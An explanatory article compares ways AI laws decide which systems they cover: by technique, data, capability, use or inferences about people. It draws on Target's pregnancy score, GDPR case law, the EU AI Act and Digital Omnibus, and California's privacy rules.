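# Regulating what AI systems infer about people, compared with regulating their technique or capability

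## What facts about an AI system can bring it under a rule?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in which systems they cover. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places many of its duties on systems intended for listed activities, such as hiring and lending. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects information about a person's health, including what a company infers from other data, such as purchases. The same product could fall under one of these laws but not the other two. Choosing whether to regulate what a system infers about people, or how it was built and what it can do, has become harder now that companies use a single model for thousands of different tasks.

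Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the term "regulatory trigger" for the property that makes a law's requirements apply, which they distinguish from the requirements themselves. A statute could use a fact about one model as its trigger and then impose duties on everything the developer does. The trigger therefore determines whom the law covers but not how strict it is. If the trigger is vague, a firm that cannot tell whether the law covers it may comply needlessly or break the law by accident, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

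### Five kinds of trigger

Software that the American retail chain Target used to guess which customers were pregnant illustrates the differences. According to *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), Target statistician Andrew Pole started with the company's baby-shower registry, where women had disclosed their due dates, and looked for changes in what those women bought. The signs included supplements such as calcium and zinc, and larger quantities of unscented lotion. Pole used about 25 products to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score for every regular female customer in the national database. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify them. According to *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014), the score probably had nothing to do with the most famous detail, a father who learned of his teenage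 daughter's pregnancy through Target's coupons. The prediction project itself was real; Pole had presented it at an industry conference in 2010.

A legislature could regulate such software with a technique-based trigger, which applies to systems built with a named method, such as machine learning. Coverage would then depend on whether the score came from a model trained on the registry or from a table of points an employee wrote by hand.

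A data-source trigger depends on what data goes into the system, and often on the sensor that captured it. Article 3 of the AI Act contains several, including its definition of a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories using their biometric data, which can include facial images. Software that identified pregnant customers from such data could meet that definition, but not if it produced the same list from till receipts.

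Capability-based triggers apply when a model can do certain things, or when its training used enough computation to suggest that it can. A score that predicts pregnancy from purchases of 25 products needs very little computation and would fall far below such a threshold. A large language model might make the same prediction from the same receipts, and the law might well cover it, but would do so whether or not the model inferred pregnancy.

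Under a use-based trigger, a rule covers a system because of the activity for which someone intends or uses it. The pregnancy score might be unregulated when used to choose coupons but come under the rule once an employer used it to screen job applicants. The AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider (the company placing the system on the market) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid a high-risk classification just by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

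The remaining kind of trigger is inference-based and applies when a system derives, predicts or evaluates something about a person. Such a rule would cover software that concluded a customer was pregnant, whatever its method, data or purpose. Washington's law works roughly this way for health. In *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy*, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General says that protected data includes, for example, a pregnancy score that a retailer calculates from purchases. The same purchases are unprotected if the retailer never uses them to identify anyone's health status. European data-protection law has a related concept, profiling, which is roughly the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects.

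A rule can also depend on facts other than these five. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a trigger based on the company, such as whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal definitions of general-purpose AI by how they bring a system into scope: a written description, a numerical capability threshold, the context of use, formal designation by an authority, or the type of content produced. None of these depends on whether the system draws conclusions about people, which is some evidence that lawmakers writing for general-purpose models have treated profiling as a matter for other laws.

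### Two meanings of "infer"

In AI law, "infer" can mean drawing conclusions about people or working out how to produce an output. A reader who confuses the two senses may mistake the AI Act for a law about profiling. Article 3(1) uses the second sense, defining an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs can be of any kind, including decisions, recommendations, predictions and text. Under *Recital 12* of the Act, this capability distinguishes AI from software that runs on rules defined only by people. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission interprets the phrase as referring to how a system is built and the techniques developers use to build it. One of the Commission's examples is software that groups chemical compounds to find new drugs, which infers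 in the sense of Article 3(1) but draws no conclusions about people.

The other sense is the everyday one of concluding something about a person from evidence. Point 39 of the same article uses this sense when it defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from biometric data. A program can infer in the everyday sense without inferring in the sense of Article 3(1). For example, an employee might program a till to mark as pregnant anyone who buys prenatal vitamins. The till reaches a conclusion about a customer, but by a rule that a person wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The limits of that definition are hard to state, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) is devoted to them. Inference-based triggers concern only the everyday sense. Engineers also use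 "inference" to mean running a finished model, as distinct from training it, and call the computing power this takes "inference compute".

### How to judge a trigger

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) derived six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition must not cover cases that need no regulation, because European law forbids measures that go further than their purpose requires. It must not leave out cases that do need regulation, or the law will be ineffective. It must also be precise and understandable. Schuett bases these two requirements on the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, which rules out statutes whose meaning people of ordinary intelligence have to guess. He adds practicability and flexibility as good legislative practice. Someone applying the definition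 should be able to decide a case with little effort from the information typically available, and the definition should remain usable as technology advances.

Applied to triggers, Schuett's requirements reduce to four questions:

- Does the trigger catch too much or too little?
- Can a firm tell in advance whether the rule covers it?
- Can an inspector check?
- Does the trigger last when the technology changes?

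Whether a firm can tell in advance if a rule will apply depends partly on when the relevant fact can be measured. Developers can estimate the computation for a training run before they start it, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, but they can generally measure a model's capabilities only after training. For inspectors, the facts closest to the harm are often the hardest to establish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) compares possible regulatory metrics and rates direct estimates of risk "high" on correlation with risk but "low" on ease of measurement. It rates training computation "medium" on correlation with risk and "high" on ease of measurement.

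Inspectors would also have had difficulty in the Target case, because nobody who saw only the mailing could have told that it was based on a pregnancy score. According to Duhigg, the company found that some women reacted badly to the baby advertisements, so it began to mix in unrelated ones, such as a lawn mower next to nappies, to make the selection look random.

A rule based on a technical measure can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the government raised it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became useless, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years.

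Schuett's list has no requirement about evasion, so a fifth question is whether a firm can easily avoid the trigger while still doing what the law was meant to control. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) uses the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that obey the text of a rule but defeat its aim. A retailer under a machine-learning rule, for example, might replace its model with a hand-written table of points and lose little accuracy. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to keep models just below a computation threshold where the method of counting leaves them room. They also point out that if a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. Something similar could happen with inferences about people, since a firm that never tests whether its model infers customers' health can truthfully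 report that it knows of no such inferences.

Schuett's own conclusion was that lawmakers should stop using the term "AI" to define what a law covers. A definition based on achieving goals takes in harmless game-playing programs, and it leaves out a self-driving car that fails at its goal because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. He proposed to define scope by the main sources of the risk that a law is meant to reduce, which he grouped into technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what it is used for) and capabilities (what it can do). He then scored each group against his requirements:

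| Requirement | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not catch too much | No | Yes | No |
| Does not catch too little | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett recommended combining different types of element because none is satisfactory alone. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled). Requiring several elements makes a rule more exact, but it also gives firms an extra condition that they can avoid meeting. Schuett's scoring does not include this drawback.

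Some of Schuett's favourable assessments look too generous today. He called capabilities precise because many are either present or absent, such as the ability to physically handle objects. But skill at a broad range of intellectual tasks comes in degrees, and benchmarks measure it poorly. He also judged that information about a system's application is easy to obtain, which is reasonable for a recruiting tool but much less so for a model that users can apply to new tasks at any time.

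This scheme has no separate category for inferences about people. Software that predicts pregnancy, for example, could be classified by application, because it is used to make that prediction, or by capability, because it is able to. Neither category quite fits a general-purpose model, which may be able to predict pregnancy but be sold for another purpose and make the prediction only sometimes. A rule based on inference would depend on whether the model actually makes the prediction.

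### Models, activations and agents

A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training. To train a language model, the developer has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout enormous quantities of text. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. A model that predicts varied text well has learned much about what the text describes, and can translate, write programs or answer medical questions without being built separately for each task. The AI Act calls such a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), older definitions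 of AI assumed that a system would perform the tasks its makers had designed it for. Target's score fits that assumption, but a general-purpose model does not, because a deployer (the organisation that uses a system in its own work) can give it tasks that the provider never considered.

A language model turns each token of the input text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the model's parameters to combine the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The parameters normally stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are computed anew for every input, and most systems discard them after the answer. Engineers don't decide what a given activation stands for; the European Commission describes networks of this kind as learning features from raw data automatically. Some of those features may concern people. If customers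 paste in shopping lists and ask for a recipe, the activations might differ systematically between pregnant customers and others, even though the recipes don't mention pregnancy. A latent inference is information about a trait that is present in the activations but not stated in the output. Pole's score was easier to inspect because it was a number stored in a company database next to a customer's identifier.

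An agent is a system in which a model plans and takes steps itself. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, lets it use tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a store of notes from earlier work. The scaffolding feeds the result of each step back to the model, which then chooses the next step, often many times before the task is complete. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the abilities and risks of such systems come increasingly from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the underlying model. For example, if a shop manager tells an agent to sell more baby goods, the agent might search the purchase records, write a program that ranks customers by how likely they are to be pregnant, save the ranking and send out coupons. The manager never requested a pregnancy score and may not know that one exists.

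## When does European law treat a system as inferring something about a person?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, has two separate tests for whether a system infers something about a person. The same software can meet one test and not the other. The definition of profiling depends on purpose, so a company profiles people when it uses software to evaluate them. The rules on sensitive traits, such as health and religion, depend on what the data would reveal, so a company can break them even if it has no interest in the trait. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling and uses it, among other things, to decide which systems count as high-risk.

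### Profiling and automated decisions

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". These aspects include work performance, economic situation, health, interests, reliability, behaviour and movements.

Automation is the easiest of these elements to establish. The definition covers "any form" of automated processing, so it can still apply when an employee checks the software's results. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection regulators, confirmed in 2018 guidelines that human involvement does not necessarily exclude an activity from the definition. A shop assistant who guesses from a customer's basket that she is pregnant is not profiling her, because no software is involved.

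Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A loyalty-card number can identify someone even without a name, if the retailer can link it to a customer. Target's finding about which products pregnant women tend to buy described customers in general, but the score it gave each customer described that particular person.

Evaluation requires some judgement about the person that goes beyond what the data already records, such as inferring from a customer's purchase history that she is probably pregnant. A European retailer that copied Target's score would therefore be profiling its customers. Profiling is not illegal in itself, but the retailer would need a legal basis, as for any use of personal data, and would have to stop profiling a customer for direct marketing if she objected.

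Article 22 sets stricter rules for important decisions that software makes on its own. People have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on sensitive data.

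Profiling and automated decisions overlap, but either can occur without the other. The retailer's pregnancy score is profiling, but using it to choose a coupon would probably not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A program that rejects every loan application from outside the country makes automated decisions without evaluating anyone's character, health or finances.

### The Court of Justice on inferred data

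None of these provisions mentions inferred data, so the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has had to work out how they apply to conclusions about a person. Its first important ruling favoured those who draw such conclusions.

*YS and Others* (2014) concerned applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands. Before deciding an application, an immigration officer wrote an internal document called a minute, which contained facts about the applicant, such as nationality and religion, and an analysis of how the law applied to their case. The applicants asked to see the minutes under their right of access to personal data. The Court held, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about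 them is accurate, and that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. Someone who disagrees with the analysis has to challenge the decision itself.

A broad reading of *YS* would let a company disclose the data it holds about a customer but withhold everything it has concluded from that data. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a separate "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019 partly because of this possibility. But *YS* concerned legal analysis by a public authority, and three years after that ruling the Court took a different view of an assessment of a person.

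Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had repeatedly failed an examination and asked to see his script. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, if they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The comments recorded the examiner's opinion of Nowak's performance and could affect his career. However, Nowak could not use the right to correct inaccurate data to change his wrong answers, because they accurately recorded what he had written.

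Under *Nowak*, a company's assessment of a customer is normally personal data, even if software produced it. The judgment does not require the assessment to be true. The judgment is less helpful to someone who wants to dispute a prediction, because the Court has not explained what would make a probability score inaccurate. A score of "70% likely to be pregnant" may be a correct output of the company's model even if the customer is not pregnant.

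The next cases concerned sensitive traits. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining special category data*, points out that this reverses the GDPR's usual approach of permitting processing subject to conditions. To process such data, a company needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of ten exceptions. Most of the exceptions suit hospitals, employers and public authorities, so an advertiser realistically has to obtain explicit consent. The fine for a breach can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

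It therefore matters whether Article 9 covers only data that states a sensitive trait or also data from which someone could deduce it. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20, 2022) arose from a Lithuanian conflict-of-interest law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to file a declaration naming his spouse or partner. The authorities published such declarations online. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a reader could usually deduce the declarant's from the two names.

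The Court held that Article 9 covers data that can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". It adopted this broad reading for all the sensitive traits in the article, because the purpose of the law was to give them a high level of protection. The wording had left room for doubt, since the article refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or beliefs but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might suggest a more direct link.

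The ruling in *OT* did not require anyone to have made the deduction, and the Lithuanian authorities were not trying to find out anyone's sexual orientation. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) dealt directly with whether a company's intentions matter. Facebook collected data about its users from other websites and apps, for example through embedded "Like" buttons, and linked it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered the company to stop doing this without consent. The German court that referred the case asked about visits to gay dating sites and political parties' websites, among others.

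According to the Court, linking such visits to a user's account is processing sensitive data if it can reveal a sensitive trait. The prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company did not set out to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. Visiting a website does not count as making the information public, so the exception for data that people make public does not apply. The Court read that exception narrowly again in an October 2024 case against Meta. As Rijo explains, a man's remark about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not permit the company to collect and analyse other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

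*SCHUFA* (December 2023) concerned who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

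The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The referring court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose the protection of Article 22 if only the lender's step counted. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to because it did not calculate it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that a company must explain intelligibly which personal data it used in an automated decision and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

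*SCHUFA* is the closest the Court has come to regulating an inference at the moment software makes it. But whether Article 22 applies to the agency depends on how lenders use its scores, which the agency does not control and may not know. The same score could be a regulated decision when sold to a bank that relies heavily on it, and ordinary profiling when sold to one that gives it little weight. This test targets the harm well, but it is hard for a firm to apply in advance.

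The Court returned to sensitive data in *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024). A German pharmacist sued a competitor for selling medicines on Amazon without asking customers to consent to the processing of health data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, thought an order allowed only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about a customer's health, because the medicines did not require a prescription and customers often buy such medicines for somebody else. He therefore thought the orders should fall outside Article 9.

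The Court held that the orders were health data because an order links a medicine, and so the conditions it treats, to a person whom the seller can identify. The Court considered it enough that the medicine is probably, though not certainly, for the person who orders it. It also noted that an order might reveal the health of someone else, such as a relative named in the delivery address.

A German court has since applied similar reasoning to ordinary shopping. According to Rijo, in November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found in a case about payment records that the contents of a shopping cart may be sensitive. This goes further than Washington State's rule on health data, because in Europe a record that a customer bought prenatal vitamins could fall under Article 9 even if the retailer never calculates a pregnancy score.

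Online advertising shows how much data this might cover. When someone opens a web page, the site can send potential advertisers a "bid request", a message describing the page and the visitor, so that they can bid for the ad space. The message can describe the page with codes from a widely used list of topics, which includes depression, HIV and religion. Combined with a device identifier, a code can reveal what a particular person has been reading about, and perhaps why, even though no field in the message is labelled "sensitive".

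The objection to this approach is that almost anything can reveal a sensitive trait to someone who knows enough. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, and a regular order of halal meat can suggest religion. The Court does not require certainty, but it has not said how probable a deduction must be before Article 9 applies. A firm may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether it holds sensitive data, particularly as better models extract more from the same records. Szpunar's stricter view would have excluded weak deductions, but judges would have had to assess the reliability of each one. Under the Court's approach, a company cannot defend itself by saying that it was not looking for the trait or its guess was wrong.

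### Bans on scoring people and predicting crime

The AI Act contains a few prohibitions that apply to particular kinds of conclusion about people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, lists nine banned practices. Two of them are social scoring and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. (Others concern emotion recognition and the use of biometric data to deduce protected characteristics.)

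The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. This is one of the few places where EU legislation expressly treats an inferred trait like a recorded one. But the ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. A city might well break this rule if it refused housing to residents because software had judged them unreliable from their library fines.

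The ban on crime prediction has no such condition about treatment, but it applies only to risk assessments based "solely" on profiling someone or assessing their personality traits. Recital 42 of the Act mentions predictions based on a person's nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts or type of car. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "solely" makes the ban easier to avoid, because a supplier could add other evidence to a system that still relies mostly on profiling. The dispute would then be about whether that evidence made any real difference.

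A system that the ban does not cover may still be high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling. It also includes profiling by or for the police when they detect, investigate or prosecute crimes.

### When profiling makes a listed system high-risk

Annex III covers eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. A provider whose system is meant for a listed use must normally treat it as high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks and arranging human oversight. Article 6(3) lets the provider claim an exemption if the system does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things:

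- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The provider assesses for itself whether its system qualifies. However, a listed system that "performs profiling of natural persons" is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling.

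Profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, but not those that profile people. Sending out coupons is not a listed use, so a retailer's pregnancy score would remain outside the high-risk rules, although it is plainly profiling. The legislature has kept a use-based trigger and used inference to correct its errors.

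The European Commission interpreted the profiling rule in paragraphs 109 to 112 of its draft guidelines of May 2026. It treats every AI system as automated, so a provider has to check only whether the system uses personal data and is intended to evaluate people. Software that uses the container number, route and payment method to assess whether a shipment breaks customs rules does not carry out profiling, because it evaluates goods.

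The Commission considers that simply classifying people by age, sex or height "does not necessarily lead to profiling". An evaluation must include some prediction, assessment or judgement, and whether it does depends on the purpose of the classification. A school that uses software to group pupils by age for swimming lessons is probably not profiling them, but an insurer that puts customers into the same age groups to predict their health is. An inspector might find no difference between the two programs, so they would need to know why each organisation groups people.

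A system may profile someone other than the person a decision is about. In the Commission's example from recruitment, an employer uses a system to find hiring decisions that are inconsistent with its earlier ones. This could qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk even if it evaluates no applicant.

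Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the European Commission describes a system that looks for unusual patterns in past decisions about public benefits. It reports them to a quality-control team but does not evaluate individual officials' performance, and the Commission says the system does not profile anyone. Both systems compare past decisions. The benefits system could become high-risk if its provider added a feature that rated the officials who made those decisions.

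The profiling rule probably changes the outcome less often than its wording suggests, since most systems that evaluate applicants would not qualify for an exemption anyway. According to the European Commission, ranking applications is normally more than a narrow procedural task, and making a specific recommendation about a case is more than preparation. The rule matters most when profiling is a side effect, as with the recruiters, or when a provider could otherwise argue that an evaluation had little influence on the final decision.

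Article 6(3) refers to a system that "performs" profiling, which seems to make the test what the system does. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, however, the test is whether the provider intends the system to evaluate people. The two tests would give different results if a recruitment tool sold only for summarising CVs also began to judge candidates' reliability. On the Commission's wording, the provider could argue that it had never intended an evaluation, although the system was performing one. The guidelines would not settle the matter, because they do not bind courts and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

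Providers also have time before the rule affects them. The original AI Act would have applied the Annex III requirements from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the following dates for the rules on AI systems:

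| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including social scoring and crime prediction | 2 February 2025 |
| Most other provisions of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans added by the amendment | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including the profiling rule | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers could use to show compliance. The European Parliament notes that they had published only one by October 2026, on quality management. Until December 2027, legal duties for profiling in Europe will come mainly from the GDPR.

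### How the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a second set of amendments, to the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, which it presented as a simplification of digital law. They are still under negotiation.

A draft that leaked shortly before the proposal would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait about a specific person. Data that only allows such a trait to be inferred, such as a spouse's name, an order for medicine or a list of visited websites, might then have lost its special protection, and *OT* would have lost much of its force. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal.

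The rest would affect inferences less directly. The Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, information would not necessarily have been personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. Suppose a retailer sends an analytics company purchase histories under code numbers, and only the retailer knows which customer each number represents. If the histories were no longer personal data for the analytics company, it could calculate a pregnancy score for each number without profiling anyone as the GDPR defines it.

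The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which companies may make fully automated decisions. The new text would have specified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then have relied on the contract exception more easily. The change would not have affected the finding in *SCHUFA* that a score can itself be a decision.

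*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, describes an exception the Commission proposed for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. Developers collect so much text from the web that some of it inevitably concerns people's health or beliefs. Under the proposal, a developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove what it finds. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

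The Council agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The member states rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data, but *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that part of it returns in a new article on pseudonymised data, which is data stripped of direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. The analytics company in the example above might also benefit, but the GDPR would apply again if it passed the data to someone who could identify the customers.

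The Council moved back towards the existing law on automated decisions early in the negotiations. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the fact that the first compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22.

The Council kept the exception for sensitive data in AI but limited it. Cornelißen explains that training data may contain such data only incidentally and as a residue, and that a developer may not collect it deliberately. A developer that finds it must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the exception for developing AI in an earlier draft would not have covered data collected through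 prompts. For example, it would not have covered a shopping list that a customer pasted into a chatbot.

These limits were written with stored training data in mind, and they fit inferences poorly. A developer can find and delete medical records in a dataset, but it cannot delete a conclusion that its model has not yet drawn from a customer's shopping list. A company that builds a system to predict health could hardly call its predictions incidental, so it would probably still need consent or another existing exception. The difficult case is a general-purpose model that makes such predictions when nobody has asked for them.

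The Council's text would also confirm that companies can develop and operate AI using personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make the commercial interests of AI companies automatically override people's rights and would leave almost no limits. On Cornelißen's more cautious reading, a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, as the existing legal basis requires, and those people could still object. The disagreement matters less for inferred sensitive traits, because a legitimate interest alone does not satisfy Article 9.

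Parliament had not agreed a position by late October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. The draft largely preserves safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the earlier text would have strengthened privacy protections and reversed some of the Commission's measures. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission.

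## How do American laws regulate inferred traits?

The United States has no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR, so most rules on inferred traits come from individual states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Several of these rules explicitly mention inferences, which the GDPR does not, but the rules have also met strong resistance. California's privacy regulator drafted broad duties for companies that profile people and then withdrew most of them, so its experience is good evidence of which inference-based triggers for legal duties can survive lawmaking.

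### California's right to see inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied since January 2020, mainly to larger companies and to those that trade in personal information. Its definition of personal information includes "inferences drawn" from other data to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, intelligence or other characteristics. The act gives people a right to know what personal information a company has collected about them. State assembly member Kevin Kiley asked whether that right covers inferences the company made itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), the California Attorney General concluded that it does, if the inference meets two conditions.

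First, the company must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the statute lists. This condition is easy to meet because the list includes purchases, online activity, location and other inferences. The underlying facts can come from the customer, a data broker or a public register. Second, the company must use the inference to create a profile, which the Attorney General takes to mean predicting a characteristic of the person. A company that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, does not have to disclose the postcode. A retailer's pregnancy score would meet both conditions.

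In his letter, Kiley suggested the counterargument that a company has not "collected" inferences it generates itself. The Attorney General replied that the right covers information collected "about" a person, which is broader than information collected from them. California courts do not have to follow the Attorney General's opinions, though they usually give them weight.

Companies had also argued that disclosing inferences would expose trade secrets. The Attorney General accepted that an algorithm may be a trade secret but pointed out that the law requires a company to disclose only what the algorithm concluded about the person asking. Nobody had given his office a concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. A company that refuses a request on this ground must explain why and prove that the secret exists. Target, for example, might have had to tell a Californian customer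 that it considered her probably pregnant, but it would not have had to disclose how it weighted the 25 products.

Her other rights would be weaker. The right to delete covers only information a company collected *from* the consumer, so the distinction that includes inferences in the right to know probably excludes them from the right to delete. She could ask the retailer to correct an inaccurate score, but as in Europe, it is hard to say what makes a probability wrong.

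The CCPA also lets people tell a company to limit its use of sensitive data, such as their religion or ethnic origin, but only if the company means to infer characteristics from it. A caterer would have to offer this choice if it used a record of a customer's religion to predict how the customer votes, but not if it used the record only to prepare suitable food.

### What became of "extensive profiling"

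The CCPA also directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) applied to technology that made decisions, replaced human decision-making or substantially facilitated it. A company would have had duties if it used such technology for a "significant decision", such as whether to lend someone money, or for "extensive profiling". According to *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, extensive profiling included profiling people at work, at school, in public places and for behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on people's past activity.

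Under either trigger, the company would have had to assess the risks beforehand, notify people, let most of them opt out, and explain the system's results to those who asked.

The main business objection was that the agency had no power to do this. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025) that the statute authorises rules only on technology that is automated and makes a decision, which would exclude model training and tools that merely inform a human decision. It also objected that five unelected board members were enacting measures the legislature had abandoned or the governor had vetoed. A bipartisan group of 18 state legislators also told the agency that it lacked authority to regulate AI, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom then wrote to the board, warning of "unintended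 consequences" and "substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

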